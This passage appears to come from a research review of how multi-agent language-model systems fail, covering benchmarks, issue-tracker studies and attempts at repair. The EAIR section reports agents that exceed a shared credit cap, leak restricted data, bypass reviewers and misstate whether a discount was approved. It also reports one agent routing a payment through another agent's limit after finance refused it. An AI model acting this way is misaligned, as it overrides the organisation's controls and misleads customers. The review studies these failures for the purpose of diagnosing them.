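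Changing the partner has a larger effect on strong models. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93, but GPT-5 paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.71 when GPT-5 spoke first and 0.76 when GPT-4.1-nano did.

### Four stages of a conversation

To explain the loss, the researchers had a language model describe 700 failed conversations. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and then into four stages that a good conversation should include:

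- *Grounding*: every claim comes from something that one of the agents can see.
- *Querying*: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- *Integration*: before the decisive claim, an agent sets out the combined information from both views.
- *Re-derivation*: the agent that receives a proposed answer works through it again before either of them submits it.

In one maze, an agent wrote out a combined map that showed a wall to the right of the starting square. It then proposed a route through the walled square, said that square was open, and submitted the answer in the same message. The conversation had included grounding, querying and integration. The error was clearly one agent's, but its partner had no chance to check the route before it was submitted.

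Four experts labelled 100 conversations for these stages. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for querying, 0.69 for integration and 0.57 for re-derivation. It was lower for grounding, the stage that covers made-up values. An automated judge agreed with the majority of the experts at 0.67 for querying, 0.73 for integration and 0.51 for re-derivation. When the judge labelled all the failed conversations, 67% lacked at least two stages, so the failure often can't be traced to a single stage. Another 13% lacked none.

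The judge's labels show which stages tend to be missing when pairs fail. To test causes, the researchers added an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompts. The four instructions together recovered 38% of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. The researchers then left out one instruction at a time. The remaining three recovered only 10% of the loss without the re-derivation instruction, but 36% without the integration instruction.

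In the original conversations, by contrast, missing integration was the best single predictor of a large loss, and re-derivation added almost nothing to the prediction. The instruction that helped most targeted a stage other than integration, so anyone choosing a fix from the correlations alone would probably have started with the wrong stage, although the confidence intervals are wide.

### Five ways to organise the same agents

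Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compare different ways of organising agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the only model. The agents estimated the probability of real events, using 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that were settled after the model's training data ended. All the designs had the same tools, prompt template and limit on the length of each reply, and none could search the web. The five designs were:

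- an ensemble, where three agents answer separately and a program averages their answers
- a debate, where agents read and criticise one another's answers
- an orchestrator that divides the question among specialists
- a pipeline of three stages
- a consensus design, where agents continue until their estimates nearly match.

Comparing the ensemble with the debate nearly isolates the effect of interaction, because agents in the ensemble never see one another's answers.

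The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better. They then split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Reliability, despite its name, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so a higher value means more error. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who gives every question the average probability has no reliability error, but also no resolution. Two designs can therefore get the same Brier score by failing in different ways.

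Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted a pattern for each design. For example, they expected the consensus design to have very low resolution because forced agreement removes differences between the agents' views. Three of the five predictions were correct in direction. The consensus design seemed to differ most from the others, but no difference between two designs remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers calculated that detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 350 questions per design.

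They also let total compute vary, arguing that equal budgets would cut some designs short or pad others, and that how much compute a design uses is one of its properties. The pipeline used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble, and the orchestrator design about 3.2 times as many. Letting compute vary is reasonable when comparing the designs as they are, but it doesn't show whether a larger ensemble would be a better use of a developer's money.

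The paper mainly criticizes MAST because a developer can't use it to predict, from a system's design, which of the 14 failure modes the system is most likely to have. This criticism is fair, since MAST describes what happened in a set of runs, and the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which linked failure modes to arrangements, had only one framework for each arrangement. But the forecasting experiment doesn't make such predictions possible either. It measures errors in probabilities, so it doesn't show which design leads agents to withhold information or skip a check.

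### Corrupting the messages on purpose

In fault injection, researchers leave the agents unchanged and corrupt a message between them, so they know exactly where the error started without having to infer it from the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a large-scale study of this kind, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Over 29,000 runs, 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

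With faulty messages, task success was 53% in a flat arrangement of agents and about 3% in sequential and hierarchical ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to an alternative path in the flat arrangement that preserved the evidence. In a pipeline, a damaged message may be the next agent's only source, so that agent can do its job properly and still produce a wrong result. Separating resistance to faults from general ability would also require comparing each arrangement's success with undamaged messages.

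### When each agent stays within its own limit

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe failures that can happen without any corrupted message or forbidden action. They built five simulated workplaces and ran each one with ten models. In one workplace, a customer contacts support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation in turn, and a different agent handles each contact. Every agent may issue credit up to its own limit, and larger amounts go to a finance agent for review. The company also caps the total credit for each customer.

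The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The researchers calculated this from the payment records, so the figure doesn't depend on a judge. The customer still got help, so a benchmark that only checked whether the agents completed the service task would count these runs as successes.

This failure is hard to attribute to one agent. Suppose the cap is $40 and three agents pay $15 each, for a total of $45. Removing any one payment would lower the total to $30, which is below the cap. Each payment is therefore a decisive error under the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and the label goes to the first agent, which paid when the customer had received nothing. Under the rule Chen and colleagues use, the last agent is to blame, because its payment made the failure inevitable.

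There is a good argument for blaming the last agent in *EAIR*, because the agents could look up the compensation policy and earlier payments, and a careful one would have seen that another payment would break the cap. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents checked the history less often and paid more. Five of the ten models exceeded the cap in all six of their runs, while two versions of GPT-5.6 did so in only two of six. No agent broke its own limit, but some were careless. It would be harder to blame either of two agents that both checked the record and then paid at the same moment.

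The other four workplaces test different kinds of failure.

| Workplace | What counts as a failure | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer credits | Total credit exceeds the shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Delegated data request | Restricted information reaches someone without permission | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Contract review | The work bypasses the reviewer who has the necessary policy evidence | 149 of 240 (62%) |
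| Discount request | The customer's email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| Incident review | The reviewer wrongly blames a supplier, as a powerful vice-president does | 24 of 120 (20%) |

Ma and colleagues count an interaction failure when a rule of the organisation no longer holds and the log shows that an interaction contributed. This definition includes failures where a single agent was at fault. In the data requests, a specialist agent could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but it didn't ask in any of the 90 runs. Many people would call that agent negligent, so the rates in the table can't be read as rates of failure where no single agent was to blame.

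Most of these workplaces also have no single-agent baseline. A single agent handling all five customer contacts might have kept track of the total, or it might also have overspent. The incident review has a better comparison because the researchers changed only who made the false claim. The relationship between the agents clearly caused failures there, since the reviewer accepted the claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer.

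A smaller experiment was designed to separate the effects of the vice-president's title and power. Power raised the rate of wrong conclusions by 25 percentage points, but with only 48 runs that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The title didn't raise the rate.

### Why the rates don't carry over to ordinary use

These experiments can show that interaction causes failures, but not how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers decide how often the conditions for failure arise. In *CooperBench*, the reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks because the team chose features that overlap. A developer who gives agents separate files would see fewer conflicts. *The Collaboration Tax* uses only puzzles that neither agent can solve from its own view. In a fault-injection study, the researchers choose which messages to damage.

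For one kind of failure, the rate in use is roughly

share of runs with the opportunity × failure rate when the opportunity arises

The experiments estimate how often agents break the cap when a customer asks several of them for credit. The share of customers who do this has to come from the company's own records. If 2% of customers did it and the agents broke the cap 78% of the time, the failure would affect about 1.6% of customers. If half of them did, it would affect 39%. The rate at which agents break the cap can also differ at a real company, which may have better payment controls, newer models or customers who push harder.

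## Failures reported from systems in use

Outsiders can rarely see a company's records of how its agents fail, so Cemri and colleagues could not label the failures of Manus. Research on multi-agent failures therefore relies mostly on open-source frameworks running benchmark tasks, which differ from ordinary use.

Benchmark tasks are often short, as in the CaptainAgent runs. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents work on one program over nearly 2,000 sessions, which gave them far more opportunity to lose track of each other's work. Benchmarks also have known answers. Sebin and colleagues could tell when an agent had misdiagnosed an outage because they knew the cause, but an engineer handling a real outage doesn't know it yet. And benchmark runs have no users who leave out details, change their minds or complain about the result.

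A system in use also tends to do one kind of job, so it may have only a few typical failures. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sorted failed runs of three open-source systems by hand. In one of them, RCLAgent, 95% of the failures came from overlooking a critical trace or querying metrics wrongly. Neither problem occurred in the other two systems, which mostly failed by writing incorrect code, dividing the task badly, or finding or editing the wrong code. Averaging the results for all three would therefore not accurately describe any of them. Judging from the percentages, the samples were probably small, perhaps 19 to 39 failures per system, and the tasks again came from test datasets.

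### Failures in papers and on GitHub

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* compares 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The GitHub failures come from 467 issue reports and proposed code changes in 229 projects, and they include failures of agents that work alone.

Each failure gets four labels. The source is "agentic" if the agent did something avoidable, "non-agentic" if outside conditions were responsible, and "mixed" if both contributed. The type is one of the 65 in the scheme. The stage is the point in the process where the failure arose, from the model's training through understanding the goal, planning and execution to the final answer. The capability is what the agent was doing, such as reasoning or carrying out an action.

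The source label separates failures that look the same to a user. A tool-call failure is agentic if the agent made up an argument, and non-agentic if the call was valid but the service was down. The failure may be mixed if the service returned a malformed response and the agent didn't check it.

| | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External service or tool failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
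| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| *All failures during execution* | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| *All failures in carrying out actions* | 17.4% | 65.5% |

The difference between the sources is large, and it remained when the researchers left out the ten largest projects and when they kept only the papers that were empirical studies of language-model agents. But the GitHub search used terms such as "crash", "timeout" and "wrong tool", which favours failures during execution. The share of execution failures ranged from 51% to 89% across four groups of search queries.

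On GitHub, 52% of the failures were agentic, 47% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. The mixed figure is a poor estimate of how many failures have several causes, because before anyone assigned labels, a language model split each report into steps with a single fault and a person checked the divisions. An outage and a missing check in the same report could therefore count as two failures, each with one source. The "agentic" label also doesn't distinguish one faulty agent from several that misunderstood each other.

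To test the labels, a second person labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels or the model's suggestions. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two people's labels.

| | Source | Stage | Capability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 failures from GitHub | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80 failures from papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The study also reports how well the main human annotator agreed on the failure type with DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model that labelled everything. Agreement was 0.72 for the papers and 0.81 for GitHub. On GitHub failures, the annotator agreed more with the model than with another person, possibly because the annotation process used language-model suggestions as candidate labels. If the annotator saw these before choosing, they would have raised agreement with the model, so agreement between people is the better guide to reliability.

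Because agentic and non-agentic failures are almost equally common, a kappa of 0.71 means that the two people disagreed about the source of roughly 15% of the GitHub failures. Errors at that rate could reverse the 52–47 split if most went in the same direction, but they are far too few to explain why external failures make up 26% of the cases on GitHub and 3% in papers.

The researchers also tried the finished scheme on 12 later papers, and 68 of the 69 failures in them fitted an existing type. This is good evidence that the scheme covers the failures described in research papers, but the researchers did not repeat the test with new GitHub reports.

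### Workflow-building platforms

Platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n let people build multi-agent systems by connecting boxes on a screen, with little programming. The 2026 study *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* examines the design of more than 6,000 public n8n workflows, including their safeguards, but a published design doesn't show how often the workflow fails.

The main source on failures is AgentFail, a dataset of 307 failed runs from ten workflows on Dify and Coze. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these "real-world failure cases" in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, but 293 of them come from the team's own runs on test inputs, some taken from familiar benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Only 14 come from users' public reports, and the team reproduced those. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow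 via Symbolic Inference* (2026) adds 136 annotated failures from n8n and also describes the AgentFail systems as real-world. The workflows resemble those people use, but the data contains little information about the failures users encounter.

Three experts labelled the AgentFail runs and discussed them until they agreed. Most causes were in individual agents, mainly limited knowledge or reasoning and poor prompts. Causes in the workflow's structure, such as a missing input check or a badly chosen dependency between steps, were less common. Platform problems, such as network trouble or an unavailable service, were the least common.

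This is nearly the reverse of the GitHub results, where external failures were the most common type. The way the researchers collected the failures probably explains much of the difference. A team that runs a thousand test inputs must already have a working set-up, while a developer often goes to GitHub because the set-up doesn't work.

The "agent-level" label also covers some mistakes by the designer. In one example, a planning agent ignored the user's time limit because its prompt didn't tell it to consider such constraints. The fix was to rewrite the prompt. The label identifies where to make the change, but the agent had followed its instructions.

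In 32% of the failures, the problem appeared in a different component from the one that caused it, so someone who reported only what they saw would identify the wrong component.

### Issue trackers of multi-agent frameworks

For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues (bug reports, questions and requests) from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A language model and then a person filtered these down to 944 issues about multi-agent systems. The researchers could identify a cause for 57% of the 944.

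| | Share of 944 issues | Share of 540 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration or workflow | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| Communication | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Memory | 14.7% | 11.1% |
| Tools | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Configuration | 3.5% (including environment) | 6.3% |
| Infrastructure | No separate category | 1.1% |

The rest includes faulty code, problems connecting components, and requests for new features, which make up 13% of the issues and aren't necessarily failures.

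The first two rows, which cover coordination in a broad sense, together account for 25% of the issues and 36% of the causes, well ahead of tools, configuration and infrastructure. "Orchestration" also includes endless loops, resource limits and agents that run in the wrong order. Only 62 issues, or 7% of the total, specifically concern coordination and handoffs between agents.

Many of the reported failures are ordinary software bugs. In one, a component that should have run several agents in sequence stopped after the first. Rehman and colleagues conclude that most orchestration issues come from weak coordination rather than the limits of individual agents. This bug fits that conclusion in that no agent was at fault, but the agents didn't misunderstand each other either, so better communication between them would not have helped.

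The categories also overlap. In one report, a CrewAI manager agent failed to delegate work because it sent structured data to a tool that expected text. The paper uses this report as an example of both an orchestration issue and a tool issue. Both labels are reasonable, and classifying similar reports differently would change the shares in the table.

The filtering has a larger problem. Two of the researchers judged 102 of 500 randomly sampled issues to be about multi-agent systems, with a kappa of 0.82. At that rate, the full collection should contain about 4,700 relevant issues, five times as many as the final set. Even at the 11% they found in an earlier sample of 100, it would contain about 2,500. They must have applied a stricter rule later or missed most of the relevant reports. They also cite one report of a missing software package as an example of an irrelevant issue, then list it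 among the causes.

*A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses broader categories and gives a different impression. It puts 1,049 issues (10%) under "agent issues" and 3,301 (31%) under "language/framework". Neither category measures coordination, so the 10% can't confirm or refute the figures from Rehman and colleagues.

### Accounts from developers

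Developers who run teams of agents can describe failures that never reach a public tracker. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress at first, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

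The work succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which statements depend on which others. Agents could use the graph to find unproved statements that were ready to work on. The platform also split the proof into separate files and made existing results searchable, so the account doesn't show how much the graph alone contributed.

Martin and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment with 1,000 agents in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). When they ran about 100 agents on one machine, the machine often ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and they had to stop or restart more than half of those runs. They then gave each agent its own small virtual machine and set up a shared database where agents could claim tasks and leave notes.

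A lack of memory is easy to notice because the run stops. Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers recognised that the earlier agents had lost track of the project, but Lean would have made this easier, since the number of proved statements shows whether the work is advancing. Teams that write reports or handle customers have no such checker. The accounts also describe unusual projects, and problems that the developers solved. They are useful for identifying failures that short benchmarks could miss, but not for estimating how common those failures are.

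### Which failures get reported

The number of reports about a kind of failure depends on three things:

reports = failures × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

Suppose a system has 100 crashes and 300 silent coordination failures, in which the agents misunderstand each other but still produce a plausible answer. Users notice every crash but only 10% of the silent failures, and they report one in five of the failures they notice. The issue tracker receives 20 reports of crashes and six of coordination failures, so crashes make up 77% of the reports but only 25% of the failures.

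The bias toward failures that produce error messages could be much stronger. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, the GitHub data contains 315 failures of external services or tools and eight planning failures, while the papers contain 11 and 32, respectively. If the two kinds were equally common in practice, a service or tool failure would have to be about 39 times as likely to enter the GitHub data. That is possible, because an unavailable service usually produces an error message that a developer can copy into a report, while a poor plan may only lead to a mediocre answer. In the MAESTRO study, about three-quarters of failures ended without an error.

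Issue trackers contain some reports of silent failures. One developer reported that when agents worked in parallel, some of their contributions were missing from the final result. Another noticed that agents kept using a placeholder web address instead of the one in their instructions. These developers were building the systems and knew what the output should look like, while a customer who receives one plausible answer has much less to compare it with.

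Someone also has to understand a failure well enough for researchers to classify its cause. Rehman and colleagues could identify a cause for 87% of implementation issues but only 55% of orchestration issues. Their table of causes therefore overrepresents problems that are easier to diagnose.

Some studies narrow the selection further. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers 409 bugs from five frameworks, and includes a report only if developers had closed it and linked it to a fix in the framework's core code. This makes the causes easier to verify. But when agents misunderstand each other because of their prompts, there may be nothing to fix in the framework, so the study would exclude the failure. It also excludes reports that describe several bugs, which could remove some failures with more than one cause.

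*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) avoids part of this problem by collecting both open and closed issues, 15,822 in all, from five frameworks. However, 57% of the issues come from LangChain, so a total across all five would mostly describe that framework. Even with closed issues included, the data cover only the problems people chose to report.

Research papers have the opposite bias, since researchers choose failures that seem interesting and usually try to keep broken services out of their experiments. Comparing the two sources therefore can't show which failures are more common in use. Finding out would require a random sample of runs from deployed systems, including runs nobody complained about, and someone who could check whether each result was right.

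## What happens when the diagnosed failures are fixed

If a label names the cause of a failure, removing that cause should make more runs succeed. A developer who thinks runs fail because no agent checks the answer can test this by adding a checker and rerunning the same tasks.

The label also limits how large the gain can be. A fix that works only by removing one failure mode can't rescue runs that never had it, so

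gain in success rate ≤ share of runs that had the failure mode and failed

If success rises by more than that, the fix changed something else too, the annotators missed some cases, or the gain was partly due to chance. Most fixes do change something else. A new checker adds instructions, conversation and computing time, any of which might help even if missing checks weren't the problem.

### MAST's two case studies

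Cemri and colleagues tried fixes on AG2 and ChatDev, using models from 2023 and 2024. Their AG2 system paired a student agent with an assistant that could run Python. The system solved 200 school mathematics problems, and the team repeated the experiment six times.

One fix was a new prompt with a clearer layout, a rule for problems with missing data, and a section requiring the assistant to verify its solution. The other replaced the original two agents with three: a solver without tools, a coder, and a verifier, which was the only agent that could end the conversation.

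| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three agents | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4o, both fixes did significantly better than the original (p = 0.03 on a Wilcoxon test, which compares results by rank), but with GPT-4 the three-agent version did not (p = 0.4). If the test compared six pairs of results, the lowest p-value it could give is 2/2⁶, or 0.031, so each fix must have beaten the original in all six repetitions with GPT-4o. Run-to-run luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. But the repetitions seem to have reused the same 200 problems, in which case they provide little evidence of how large the gains would be on other problems.

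With the new prompt, the system solved about ten more problems out of 200, but it's unclear which of the prompt's changes helped. The prompt tells the assistant to answer "None" when data is missing, which could turn a run like the one on the ribbon problem into a success without any better checking. It also tells the assistant to put only numbers in the answer box, which might simply make answers easier to score automatically.

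The three-agent version tests more directly whether missing verification causes failures, and the result depended on the model. GPT-4 may have been a poor verifier. The new arrangement may also have caused problems, because the solver could no longer run code.

Cemri and colleagues used an LLM judge to label failures in runs from before and after the fixes. They conclude from the labels that rearranging the agents worked better than changing the prompts in both AG2 and ChatDev. In AG2, however, the new three-agent arrangement never solved more problems than the new prompt did. Apparently, one fix can remove more failure labels than another without producing more correct answers.

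The first fix for ChatDev allowed only the senior agent in a discussion to end it, because the chief product officer agent had been cutting off talks with the chief executive agent. It also told the reviewing agents to look for edge cases specific to the task. The second fix sent programs back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they satisfied every review comment or the maximum number of rounds was reached. The team tested both fixes on 32 small programs and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises.

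| | Small programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | about 147 of 164 (89.6%) |
| Tighter roles | 11 of 32 (34.4%) | about 148 of 164 (90.3%) |
| Review loop | 13 of 32 (40.6%) | about 150 of 164 (91.5%) |

The rise from 25% to 41% looks large, but it is only five programs. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, gives p = 0.29 for 8 against 13. A paired test would be more sensitive because both versions attempted the same tasks, but it requires knowing which tasks each version solved, and the paper gives only totals. The best case for the review loop is that it solved the original eight and five more. If the loop had no real effect, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and the two-sided p-value would be

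2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The lowest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, both for the tighter roles and for the review loop's three extra HumanEval exercises. So none of the ChatDev gains is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The fixes may still have worked, but the team would have needed about 140 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 25% to 41%.

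Cemri and colleagues credit the improvement of 9.4 percentage points to better role specifications alone, but role violations may be too rare to account for all of it. Their judge found violations in only 4 of 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen, and in none of the roughly 30 ChatDev runs that they used to compare successes with failures. If violations were as rare in this test, removing them would rescue about one program in 32, while the improvement amounts to three. The new instructions to the reviewers could explain the rest, and so could chance.

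Both case studies also lack a control for computing time. A verifier or review loop adds model calls, but the team didn't test the original system with the same number of extra calls and no diagnosis, for example by telling the agents to revise their work for as many rounds without pointing them to a particular problem.

### Targeted repair against another try

*Repair or Resample?* examines whether repairs fix the failure or just give the system another chance. Luan and colleagues started from the 536 failed web runs they had labelled by hand. All the runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its randomness setting at zero, but when the team reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. With outcomes this unstable, some failed runs will succeed on a second try without any repair.

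Their tool, SymTrace, reduces this problem by recording every model call and tool call in a run. To test a repair, it restarts the system and returns the recorded results up to a chosen step, after checking that each request matches the record. It then adds an instruction at that step and lets the system continue live. Any difference from the original run must therefore arise after the intervention, although the live part can still vary by chance.

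The team first checked how reliably a replay from the step where the failure began would reproduce that failure. It did so in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns. In 71% of cases the replay reused only two or three recorded events, so most of the run was new.

They then compared six ways of repairing a failure. Three restarted the whole task and had up to three attempts:

- an unguided rerun
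- self-reflection, where the system saw its failed answer and had to consider what was wrong with it
- a critic, where the system saw its failed answer with a fixed instruction to check assumptions and evidence.

The other three replayed the run to one step and had a single attempt. Two gave a general instruction to recheck the work, one at the last step and the other at a random step. The third, the targeted repair, looked for symptoms from the team's four MAST-based categories. Simple rules flagged signs such as a repeated web address or a final answer given despite an unresolved error, and a language model confirmed or rejected each flag. At the first step with a high enough score, the system received an instruction naming the symptoms and the evidence for them. The method didn't use the correct answers.

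| Method | Attempts | AG2 | CrewAI | Magentic-One | All 536 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 1 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Random step | 1 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Critic | Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.7% | 2.2% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Unguided rerun | Up to 3 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| Targeted repair | 1 | 16.4% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 20.1% |

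The targeted repair rescued 108 runs, and the unguided rerun rescued 37. Of these, 94 were rescued only by the targeted repair and 23 only by the rerun. The difference was significant in each framework, though least clearly in AG2 (p = 0.024). Telling the system to reflect on its answer worked no better than giving it no guidance.

This is much better evidence than MAST's case studies that a diagnosis can help, but the reruns may have been a weak baseline. They averaged about two recorded API calls for every three attempts, while a failed run that the paper prints as an example had three calls. Either many calls went unrecorded or many reruns stopped early. The prompt for all three restart methods also instructed the system to return only the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which agents could easily read as permission to skip the web research.

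The random-step repair is a fairer comparison because it also continues the original run. But the targeted repair used both a different step and a different instruction, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Their scoring also favours earlier steps, which leave more of the run to redo. They didn't test the general instruction at the suspicious step. If that also repaired 20% of failures, the labels would help locate where to intervene, but their content would add nothing.

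A correct answer also doesn't always mean that the failure was repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the pages it read didn't contain the weather records. An unguided rerun also lacked the records, but it gave an answer of 30%, based on general knowledge, and the benchmark's automatic check marked it correct. The same kind of check determined which of the 108 targeted repairs counted as successes.

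### Repairing the rules of a workplace

In *EAIR*, Ma and colleagues used language models to diagnose and repair failures in their five simulated workplaces. An auditor agent read the log of a failed run, without being told which failure the researchers were testing for, and cited the steps that led to the failure. A second agent changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The agents weren't allowed to alter the models, the task or the scoring. The team then ran each repaired workplace 20 times with GPT-5.6 Sol.

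| Workplace | Repair | Failures after repair | Failures before repair, GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer credits | Check each payment against the customer's total from all agents | 0 of 20 | 2 of 6 (Sol) |
| Delegated data request | Send the requester's identity and permissions with the request | 0 of 20 | 6 of 9 (Terra) |
| Contract review | Require a real legal review before signing | 0 of 20 | 4 of 24 (Terra) |
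| Discount request | Check the email more strictly before it goes out | 3 of 20 | 2 of 15 (Terra) |
| Incident review | Check the evidence independently before the official report | 0 of 20 | 0 of 12 (Terra) |

The repaired workplaces had three failures in 100 runs, compared with original rates of 20% to 78%. The original rates average over ten models, though, many of them much more prone to these failures than the one tested here, and the team ran no unrepaired workplaces alongside the repaired ones. Only the customer credits have earlier runs with the same model, so the other figures in the last column come from a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra never blamed the supplier in the incident review even before the repair, so the repair may not explain the zero there. The discount workplace shows no sign of improvement.

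The original and retest figures for contracts probably use different definitions of failure. In the 149 original failures, the workflow had bypassed the qualified reviewer. But when the team picked runs for the auditor, they had only four unused failures left, so they must have been using a narrower definition by then. If they counted only runs where the defect passed every stage, including approval, just 6 of the 240 original runs qualify. At that rate, 20 unrepaired runs would contain no failures about 60% of the time. The retest also used only defective contracts, so a workflow that never signed anything would have got a perfect score.

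The data request and customer credit repairs are more convincing. Both put a missing rule into the software, where it applies even if an agent loses track of it. The credit cap almost guarantees an end to the overspending, but it also confirms the diagnosis, because the agents had overspent when nothing added up their payments.

Even these repairs had limits. In the credit workplace, agents sometimes issued a payment that finance had rejected by using another agent's own limit, which kept the total below the cap but ignored the refusal. In the data workplace, the team counted a task as done if the answer contained at least one relevant keyword. In the run the team describes in detail, the new check rejected three calls to the specialist, and the assistant fell back on a public directory. The repair stopped the leak, but the employee may have got a less useful answer.

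The auditor found 30 other problems in the 100 repaired runs. The researchers classified 14 as separate risks and 14 as operational failures, and couldn't establish any harm from the other two. The repairs didn't necessarily cause the 30 problems, since the auditor had also found problems in 33 of 56 unrepaired runs without the target failure. But one version of the evidence check in the incident workplace blocked well-supported reports until the team corrected it.

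### Letting failure labels guide a redesign

The AdaMAST study by Cemri and colleagues includes a control that the original case studies lacked. On four other benchmarks, the team ran the same program that had rewritten the olympiad system and kept the versions that scored well. For each benchmark, they compared free-text criticism with AdaMAST's failure codes, using the same starting system and search budget for both.

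| Benchmark | Test problems | Before search | Free-text criticism | Failure codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about text) | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

Searches guided by the failure codes did better than searches guided by free-text criticism on all five benchmarks, by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The free-text searches achieved between 44% and 81% of the total improvement, so much of the apparent benefit of diagnosis comes from having a program try many designs. The two largest benchmarks had only one search per condition. The other three had two to five searches each, but at most 40 problems.

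The evidence for MAST's fixed list is weaker. The team compared it with free-text criticism only on OlympiadBench, where it scored 1.6 points higher, less than one standard error for that many problems. They also had coding agents check their own work against a list of failures during a run. SWE-agent fixed 34 bugs with the MAST list, 30 with free-text reflection and 25 without such checks. Claude Code, which already checks its work, went from 64.0% to 67.3% with the MAST list and to 70.7% with tailored codes.

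These trials show that failure labels can be useful hints, but not that any particular label identified the cause correctly. In the olympiad system, for example, one label indicated that branches of the system had produced conflicting final answers. The next successful redesign changed how the verifier influenced the choice of answer, but it also moved the planner and added prompts about assumptions.

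### Why were the gains modest?

Cemri and colleagues read their case studies as evidence that multi-agent systems need deeper redesign. They call changes to prompts and to the arrangement of agents "tactical" and argue for structural strategies, such as thorough verification at several levels, standard communication protocols, better memory, and agents that act only when confident enough. On this view, the labels described real weaknesses, but the fixes were too superficial.

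The labels may instead describe symptoms. An agent that doesn't understand a problem may repeat steps, ignore another agent's correction and approve a wrong answer. Rules against each of these behaviors would reduce the failures recorded in the log, but the agent still wouldn't understand the problem.

Modest gains aren't enough to tell which of these views is right, because even a perfect fix for a real cause can have a modest effect. Suppose three independent causes each ruin 37% of runs. The success rate is then 0.63³, or 25%. Eliminating one cause raises it to 0.63², or 40%, which is almost exactly what ChatDev achieved with its review loop. Eliminating a second raises it to 63%, and eliminating the third raises it to 100%. Each fix gains more than the one before because fewer other causes remain to make the same runs fail.

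This suggests testing the fixes together as well as one at a time. The combined gain should be large if the labelled behaviours cause the failures, but if they are symptoms, success should stay low even after they have all gone. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to single runs, replaying each one to find the smallest sets of changes that make it succeed. A change that looks useless alone may be necessary alongside another.

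It is also important to check whether a fix removed the behaviour it was meant to remove.

| Labelled behaviour after the fix | Success rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Rises, mainly on tasks where it had occurred | The label was close to a cause |
| Gone | Unchanged, even with the other fixes in place | The label described a symptom |
| Still there | Unchanged | The fix was too weak to test the label |
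| Still there | Rises | The fix worked in some other way |

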